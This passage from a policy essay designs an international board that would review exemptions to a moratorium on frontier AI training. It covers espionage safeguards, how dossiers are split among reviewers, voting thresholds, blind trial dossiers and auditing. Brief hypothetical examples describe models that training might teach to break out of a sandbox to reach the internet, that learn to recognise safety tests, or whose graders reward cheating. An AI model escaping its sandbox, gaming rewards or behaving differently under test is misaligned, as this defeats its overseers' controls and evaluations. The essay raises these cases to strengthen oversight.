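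A leaked method could also weaken the cap that the board exists to protect, by spreading the kind of progress that a moratorium is meant to slow. If the medical dossier described a way to train with a third of the usual computation, a rival could get the abilities of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP model from a run of 10^24 FLOP, which would not need an exemption under the MIRI drafts.

Chip locations are sensitive even for small runs. A thousand H100s fit into an ordinary commercial building, which a rival might never find without the dossier, whereas satellites can easily spot the largest data centres.

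### Comparing the defences

None of the usual defences against espionage is enough alone.

| Defence | What it would help prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff employed by the board | Governments placing their own officers, as at UNSCOM | A member who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat |
| Mixed-nationality teams | One country's technicians working unobserved | A member who memorises a method |
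| Divided dossiers | One spy taking everything | Several spies, or one in the right place |
| Neutral host site | Routine debriefing by a great power | Hackers, and the host's own intelligence service |
| Ban on outgoing intelligence | Official sharing that becomes spying | Secret reports by individuals |

The board should extend the ban on secondment from voting members to technicians and translators, who may see as much as the experts. It also has to control its equipment. UNSCOM's antennas were in relays that a government had supplied, so the board should buy its computers on the open market and have technicians from two countries inspect them together.

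Mixing nationalities helps only if the board does it for each task. UNSCOM had a Swedish and then an Australian chairman, but Americans built and maintained the relays. Larger teams create more chances for a leak. If each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of secretly working for a state, the chance of at least one spy is about 4 percent in a team of two and about 20 percent in a group of 11. Assigning two people of different nationalities to a task is better than assigning one, but giving all 11 voting members the whole dossier to reassure everybody would be a mistake.

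The board's site has to be in some country, and that country's government will have more power over it than any other. This can be useful, because the host's intelligence service can help protect the board. In The Hague, Dutch intelligence spotted the Russian team a day after it arrived, with help from a partner service. The OPCW would probably not have noticed the team's car in a hotel car park. But countries with such capable services are often allied to a great power, and a Chinese applicant might worry about what the partner service got in return.

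The best protection against espionage is to keep little worth stealing at the board's headquarters. Reviewers can read the most sensitive material at the applicant's premises, under the controls for reading rooms and devices. The host country's police would guard the outside of the headquarters, and the board's own staff, drawn from several countries, would run the network inside.

A ban on sharing intelligence outside the board needs a short list of exceptions, or members will invent their own. The board still has to publish findings, report to the council of states and warn governments of imminent danger. It should send any warning to all member states at the same time, so that none gains an advantage.

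State delegates are harder to guard against, because they may lawfully report everything they hear to their governments. They should get a version of the dossier without methods, supplier names, addresses or security weaknesses, and leave the room when the voting members discuss those details. This makes it harder for a delegate to defend the board's finding at home, because she can't say that she checked the evidence herself. Without this limit, however, the American delegate could lawfully send a Chinese applicant's methods to Washington.

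### How to divide a dossier and still judge the whole run

UNMOVIC shared the sites and timing of inspections only with people who needed to know. An exemption board could likewise show each part of a dossier only to the reviewers who need it, but some dangers are visible only when someone reads two parts together.

Suppose the medical applicant's sandbox connects to the internet only through a server that supplies approved software. The security engineers find this acceptable. In another part of the dossier, the RL plan rewards the model for finishing tasks faster, and some tasks go faster with software that is not on the approved list. The RL engineers accept this because they assume the model cannot get such software. A person who read both parts would see that training might teach the model to break into the server to reach the internet.

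The board can reduce this risk by withholding details instead of whole subjects. All 11 voting members would read the complete safety case, including how the sandbox works and what the training rewards. Four items would go only to the people who have to check them, identified by the letters in the matrix of fields: the exact training recipe, the data suppliers' names, the address of the chips and the list of unrepaired security weaknesses.

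| Sensitive item | Specialists who see it | Also seen by |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | A, B, C | G, H |
| Data sources | D, K | G, H |
| Chip locations | A, F | G, H |
| Security weaknesses | E, F | G, H |

G and H review the safety case, so they need to follow an argument from one part to another. This plan has 17 combinations of a person and a secret, compared with 44 if all 11 members saw all four items. Each specialist would also write down the assumptions behind their finding, such as "the model cannot install software", and G and H would check them against the other parts.

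The plan has two weak points. F would know both where the chips are and how to break in, which is dangerous, but the board has too few security experts to split this knowledge between members. G and H would know everything, so a competent intelligence service would try to recruit one of them and ignore the rest. Neither should be American or Chinese, and they should read the four items only when both are present and only on the applicant's premises. H is also the chair, whose other duties already attract pressure, so the board might prefer to train another independent member to read the items instead.

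Members may reasonably object to voting on evidence they haven't seen. They could ask for access to a particular item and give a reason, which the board would record. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could vote no. Since a finding needs eight of the 11 votes, an applicant that insisted on too much secrecy would risk losing its clearance.

### Would the board miss undeclared facts?

Critics of strict separation can point out that inspectors often fail to find what a state or company hides. UNSCOM took four years to establish that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, even with a lot of outside help, and the breakthrough came when Saddam's son-in-law defected. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix himself told the Security Council that inspectors in a closed society needed defectors and government intelligence. An exemption board might never learn on its own that the medical applicant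 plans to continue the run at an undisclosed second data centre after the inspectors leave.

This is a good reason to accept intelligence, which the ban on outgoing intelligence allows. The harder objection to the ban is that governments will supply less if they get nothing back. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that UNMOVIC would be wrong to refuse to share information in both directions. When inspectors found equipment with both civilian and military uses, for example, they routinely asked the country that had supplied it for more information. The institute distinguished this from spying, in which a state uses inspections for missions outside the inspectors' mandate.

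The distinction is sound in principle but hard to maintain. The Shake the Tree intercepts, for example, served both purposes. A board can often avoid the problem by asking states for general records instead of sending them an applicant's data. To find out whether the medical applicant has more chips than it declared, the board could ask the country that exported them for its complete export records and compare these with its own list of serial numbers. Sending the list to that country would reveal the size of the applicant's cluster.

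Intelligence can also be wrong. Blix told the BBC that tips from British and American intelligence led to finds in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction (PR Watch's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Weapons Inspectors*). Tips about AI developers would probably be even less reliable, because the governments that send them may want a competitor's application to fail.

Even a fairly good intelligence source would produce many false alarms. Suppose one applicant in 20 is hiding something important, and an intelligence service sends a warning about 80 percent of those applicants and 20 percent of the honest ones. Only about 17 percent of its warnings would then be correct. The board should therefore investigate when it receives a warning, but never refuse an application because of one. It should also tell the applicant what the warning alleges, since there may be an innocent explanation.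 If the service forbids that, the board should rely only on what its own reviewers can find.

The board has other sources of information that don't depend on governments. UNMOVIC could buy satellite images commercially, which UNSCOM could not do in the 1990s. Electricity bills, chip purchases and private interviews with engineers can also expose an undeclared site. Unlike the inspectors in Iraq, the board can leave the prohibition in place until the applicant has explained a discrepancy, but this only works on developers who apply. The states in the agreement would need their own inspectors and intelligence services to find developers who train in secret, and the board should stay out of that work.

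## Reaching a recommendation and testing the board's judgement

After the reviewers have examined the medical dossier, the board must combine its 11 voting members' opinions into a recommendation. The order in which members read, talk and vote affects the result, and researchers have measured some of these effects in other expert committees.

### From assigning reviewers to giving reasons

The timetable below is invented, like the application. The ten weeks start when the reviewers accept that the dossier is complete.

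| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The chair assigns two reviewers to each field, and members declare their interests before they open the dossier |
| 2–3 | Each member reads the evidence and writes a private first opinion, with numerical estimates |
| 4–7 | The chair circulates the opinions, and reviewers question the applicant and visit its premises |
| 8 | State delegates ask their questions and leave, and the voting members discuss the case |
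| 9 | Members revise their estimates in private and then all vote at once |
| 10 | The board issues its findings, reasons and dissents |

The board checks for recusals before members read the dossier, because a member who withdraws afterwards has already seen its contents. Suppose member A's brother has just joined the applicant. A withdraws, an outside forecaster advises member B without voting, and the board needs seven of the remaining ten votes to meet its two-thirds rule.

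First opinions should include estimates that the board can check later. Suppose D estimates a 5 percent chance that the model will exceed the limit on laboratory troubleshooting at the second checkpoint, and K estimates 40 percent. When they compare notes, they learn that D assumed the data supplier had removed dangerous genetic sequences, while K had found some in a sample. The board asks the applicant to remove them, and the applicant agrees. In week 9, D estimates 4 percent and K 10 percent. They don't have to agree, and the report can give both figures.

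The applicant should answer questions in writing, and each answer should go to every member entitled to see that part of the dossier. Private calls would let the applicant lobby the members with the most doubts.

Members should vote on safety, need and checking separately, and then on whether the run meets all three tests. Without the final vote, a run could pass with very little support. For example, if eight of the 11 members vote yes on each test but a different three vote no each time, only two members think the run meets all three.

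The written recommendation should state each finding, the evidence behind it, the range of members' estimates and the conditions of approval. Dissenting members should say what evidence would have changed their minds, so that a refused applicant knows what to supply next time. The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) also requires written reasons for the EU panel's alerts about dangerous models.

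### Burden of proof and the meaning of silence

The applicant should bear the burden of proof, as nominating states do under the ozone treaty. If the evidence leaves members undecided, the prohibition stands. On safety, the applicant should have to convince eight members that the risk is below a limit the states have set in advance. A lower standard, such as "more likely than not", would be enough for need, because a mistake about need is much less dangerous.

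The board should publish in advance the evidence it expects for each type of run. Otherwise, developers can fairly object that a strict burden of proof amounts to a total ban, because nobody can prove an untrained model safe. If an applicant supplies the expected evidence, members who still have doubts should have to identify a specific defect. The applicant would still have to persuade them, but they could not keep adding requirements.

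Silence should never count as approval for a run above the cap. The 30-day rule in the If Anyone Builds It draft applies only to smaller runs, where it has some merit because it stops slow officials from blocking routine work. Above the cap, the same rule would reward delaying the board. An applicant could send 50,000 pages at the last minute, or a government could keep a key reviewer from attending, and the run would start without a vote or any reasons for outsiders to challenge.

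If silence counts as refusal, a state could stall a rival's application for years without having to defend a refusal. The board should have a deadline, perhaps 16 weeks. If it misses the deadline, the chair should have to publish the cause of the delay. An independent tribunal could then order the board to vote by a certain date, but should not be able to grant the exemption itself.

### Private estimates before discussion

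The timetable follows the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts give private estimates, discuss one another's answers, and then give a second round of private estimates, which an organiser combines.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and later compared their estimates with what happened. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. In the second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

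The gains from revision were small, and because every group held a discussion, the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of simply thinking again. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge usefully predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Participants were also overconfident. In the first round, the typical person's 80 percent ranges contained the right answer only 69 percent of the time. These results support recruiting forecasters for their record of predictions instead of their reputation.

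Judging a dossier is more like judging whether a scientific claim is sound than like predicting starfish numbers. The method may help with that kind of judgement too. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the method has produced accurate predictions of which research findings other scientists could replicate.

Researchers have begun to use similar methods on AI risks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. One ransomware scenario required 50 such sets from each expert, so a board would have to limit itself to the few numbers that could change its decision. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks over three rounds and saw one another's anonymous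 reasons between rounds. For some of the ratings, the researchers counted a result as consensus only if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it.

These projects show that the method is practical for AI, but they don't show that its answers are right, because forecasts of AI misuse are much harder to check than starfish counts. The board should not push for consensus. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does not require experts to agree or to change their first estimates when they give their second.

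### Voting all at once

Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted one after another and explained their votes as they went, but since then they have voted simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent to 26 percent. Discussions covered a wider range of topics, and members directed more of their questions to each other. A smaller share of the drugs they recommended later left the market or received the FDA's boxed safety warning, even though the committees recommended slightly more drugs.

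One explanation for the earlier unanimity is herding, in which people copy those who vote before them. Newham and Midjord (2020), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that 9 percent of sequential votes were cast this way. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones, so a board that relies on a roster may be more exposed to it. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* puts more weight on the discussion. When members vote simultaneously, they can't learn from each other's votes, so they have to find out beforehand what their colleagues know. Both explanations favour simultaneous voting, although other changes at the FDA after 2007 may have contributed to the better results.

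Simultaneous voting does not remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices and finds that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simple herding would put later speakers in the minority less often, so perhaps the early speakers set the direction of the debate and won over most of the others. An exemption board can draw lots for the speaking order, and the written first opinions let late speakers share their views before the discussion begins.

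### The arithmetic of voting rules

All the figures in this example are invented. To keep it simple, suppose all 15 members of the board can vote. Each honest member has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe run and the same chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one, and members err independently. If *n* honest members each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them err is:

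P(at least k errors) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*. A simple majority is eight votes and a two-thirds majority is ten. If three members always approve, an unsafe run needs only five mistaken votes from the 12 honest members to be approved under a simple majority, or seven under the two-thirds rule.

| Wrong result | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
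|---|---|---|
| Unsafe run approved, all members honest | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Unsafe run approved, three members always approve | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Safe run refused, all members honest | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Safe run refused, three members always refuse | 7.3% | 44% |

The two-thirds rule cancels out the effect of three captured members, but when everyone is honest it refuses about 15 times as many safe runs as a simple majority does. It would also let three members who refuse everything block nearly half of all safe runs.

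The plan with 11 voting members is stricter still, because it requires eight votes, which is closer to three-quarters than to two-thirds. With the same error rates, it would wrongly approve 0.02 percent of unsafe runs if all members were honest, and 1 percent if three always approved. But it would refuse 16 percent of safe runs. Lowering the threshold to seven votes would cut that to 5 percent, but would raise wrongful approvals to 5.6 percent if three members always approved. Eight votes is probably the better choice, since a refused applicant can return with more evidence and nobody can recall a dangerous model.

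Pausing a run that has already started calls for a lower threshold. But if any four of the 11 members could order a pause, a safe run would have a 41 percent chance of at least one needless pause at its three checkpoints. A simple majority of six would reduce that to about 3.5 percent and still miss only 1.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints.

All of this assumes that members make mistakes independently, which they won't. Suppose the honest members share a blind spot in 10 percent of unsafe cases, perhaps because they all trust a safety test that the model has learned to recognise. In those cases everyone approves. With 15 honest members, the board approves 10.4 percent of unsafe runs under a simple majority and 10.0 percent under the two-thirds rule. Even a unanimity rule wouldn't bring the figure below 10 percent.

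In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that the group's members judge independently and are each right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real groups fall short of this because people who rely on the same evidence and methods tend to make the same mistakes, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. Such a group, however large, "cannot beat the facts" available to it.

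The board can therefore reduce errors from shared blind spots more by using a wider range of evidence than by changing its voting rule. If an outside team with different methods caught half of the cases that every member missed, wrongful approvals would fall from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Adding four members with the same training would make almost no difference.

### Trial dossiers and disguised tests

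Outsiders can test the board by giving it cases with known answers. An auditor could take the records of a training run that finished before the moratorium, remove the names and insert a flaw. For example, the compute account might leave out the attempts generated during RL, or the RL plan might reward the model for getting around its sandbox. Some of the test dossiers should be sound, because otherwise a board that refuses everything would pass the test.

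Forensic laboratories have experience with such tests. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began slipping mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work, starting with toxicology. It also had a second analyst re-examine some firearms evidence without knowing the first one's finding. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff studied the flow of real cases in each section so that the mock ones would look genuine. This seems to have worked, since analysts recognised only 51 of 901 completed test cases.

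*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite correct answer, or about 43 percent. When the items came from different guns, the rate was 74 percent. (The paper gives an overall rate of 40.3 percent because it counts all 558 comparisons.)

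The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer if the evidence is poor, and it deliberately made some of the evidence difficult. However, an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never make a recorded error. An exemption board could likewise get a perfect score by answering "unable to assess" on every hard dossier. The auditor should decide beforehand which trial dossiers contain enough evidence for a verdict, and count "unable to assess" as a failure on those.

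Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for AI evaluators, some of them hidden in routine work. It would be nearly impossible for an auditor to pass off an invented dossier as real to an exemption board, because reviewers visit the applicant's premises and there are few frontier developers to impersonate. With a real applicant's consent, the auditor could instead plant a single flaw in a real dossier, such as a grader that rewards cheating. The auditor would have to reveal the flaw before the vote so that it did not affect the applicant's case.

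Tests of the whole board can prove only so much, because each takes so much work that the board can run few of them. At 90 reviewer-days each, four trial dossiers a year would add a sixth to the hypothetical workload of 24 requests. If two of the four were flawed, the board would see ten flawed dossiers in five years. Even if it caught all ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Short tests of individual skills would produce evidence much faster. An RL engineer might check 20 graders in a few days, and a security engineer might look for the escape route in each of several small sandboxes.

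### Scoring members' forecasts

Approved runs also let the auditor test members' judgement. If members estimate eight results for each of the medical run's three checkpoints, the auditor can compare 24 estimates per member with the actual results. A member whose 80 percent ranges contain only half the results is probably overconfident. But one surprise can make several estimates wrong at once, so the auditor should wait for a few runs before drawing conclusions.

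Some studies go further and give more weight to experts with better scores. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization project on food-borne disease, scores experts on questions from their own field. Experts earn more weight if their stated uncertainty fits the true answers and their ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies that found such weights can improve group judgements.

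The board could weight members' forecasts of a model's abilities by their past accuracy, where it can check the forecasts against results. It should not weight their votes this way, because someone who predicts test scores well may not judge acceptable risk well, and governments would fight over how members were scored.

Scores from approved runs also leave out the board's refusals. Nobody finds out whether a refused model would have been safe, so wrongful refusals go unnoticed. The board could partly fill this gap by asking refused applicants who train a smaller, lawful model to share the results. Members would forecast those results in advance. If the smaller models were repeatedly less capable than forecast, members might be overestimating the danger of larger ones too.

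### A second panel on a sample of cases

Having a second panel review the same case can show how much a verdict depends on who reviewed it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried this in 2014 and 2021. In 2021, the organisers sent 10 percent of the papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

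The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35 percent. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which matches the 2014 result reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Reviewers were even less consistent about ethics. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

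These rates probably overstate how often two exemption panels would disagree. Conference reviewers are unpaid, have much less time than an exemption panel would, and judge a paper's merit instead of testing it against a published limit. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that many of the papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. The unanimous but opposite verdicts are still a reason not to treat a vote of 11 to 0 as proof.

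For an exemption board with 24 cases a year, a 10 percent sample would be two or three cases. Having a second panel review six cases would take another 540 reviewer-days. If the true rate of disagreement were 23 percent, six cases would have a 79 percent chance of producing at least one disagreement, but estimating the rate would take several years. The second panel should include people from outside the usual roster, since two panels with the same training may agree only because both missed the same problem.

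NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee accepted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. An exemption board should not let one favourable panel decide. Requiring both panels to clear the run would be safer, but if each wrongly refuses 16 percent of safe runs and they err independently, a safe run drawn for the sample would have about a 30 percent chance of being refused. A fairer rule would have the two panels meet, find out why they disagree and vote again together, with the prohibition in force until they finish.

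### Votes by interest and nationality

The independent statistician who studies the sealed votes should compare them with members' declared interests and nationalities, as researchers did with financial ties on the FDA's committees. Suppose the two American members vote on eight Chinese applications in a year and oppose them in 12 of their 16 votes, while other members oppose such applications half the time. If each vote were a coin toss, 12 or more votes against would occur about 4 percent of the time. That justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bias, especially since two colleagues who hear the same evidence do not vote independently.

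Publishing totals for a group of only two or three members would nearly reveal how each person voted. The statistician should therefore publish figures only for larger groups, and report any suspicious pattern in a group that small confidentially to the tribunal that handles misconduct.

### Signs of capture and of reflexive refusal

Board members can become too strict as well as too lenient. Everyone will know who approved a run that ends in disaster, but the patients a rejected medical model would have helped may never find out. A member who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse regardless of the evidence.

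| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates move towards approval after meetings with the applicant, with no new evidence on file | Capture | The meeting cleared up a misunderstanding |
| Reports copy the applicant's wording, and reviewers ask fewer questions each year | Capture | Applicants have learned what to submit |
| Applicants from powerful states do better than others with similar dossiers | Capture | They answer questions more fully |
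| Flawed trial dossiers pass | Capture or incompetence | The flaws were unusually obscure |
| Sound trial dossiers fail | Reflexive refusal | The auditor left out important evidence |
| Every answer from the applicant leads to a new demand | Reflexive refusal | The answers revealed new problems |
| The board often returns "unable to assess" without naming the missing item | Reflexive refusal | Naming the item would reveal a secret |

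The approval rate alone proves little, as the methyl bromide record shows. Trial dossiers are more informative because the auditor knows the right answer.

The auditor should not review applications, since it would then be checking its own work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that overseers of AI evaluators examine a mix of randomly chosen cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. An exemption board's auditor could do the same and publish the results. If the auditor finds an unsupported conclusion, it should be able to send the case to a new panel and have any run under way paused, but not to approve a run that the board refused.
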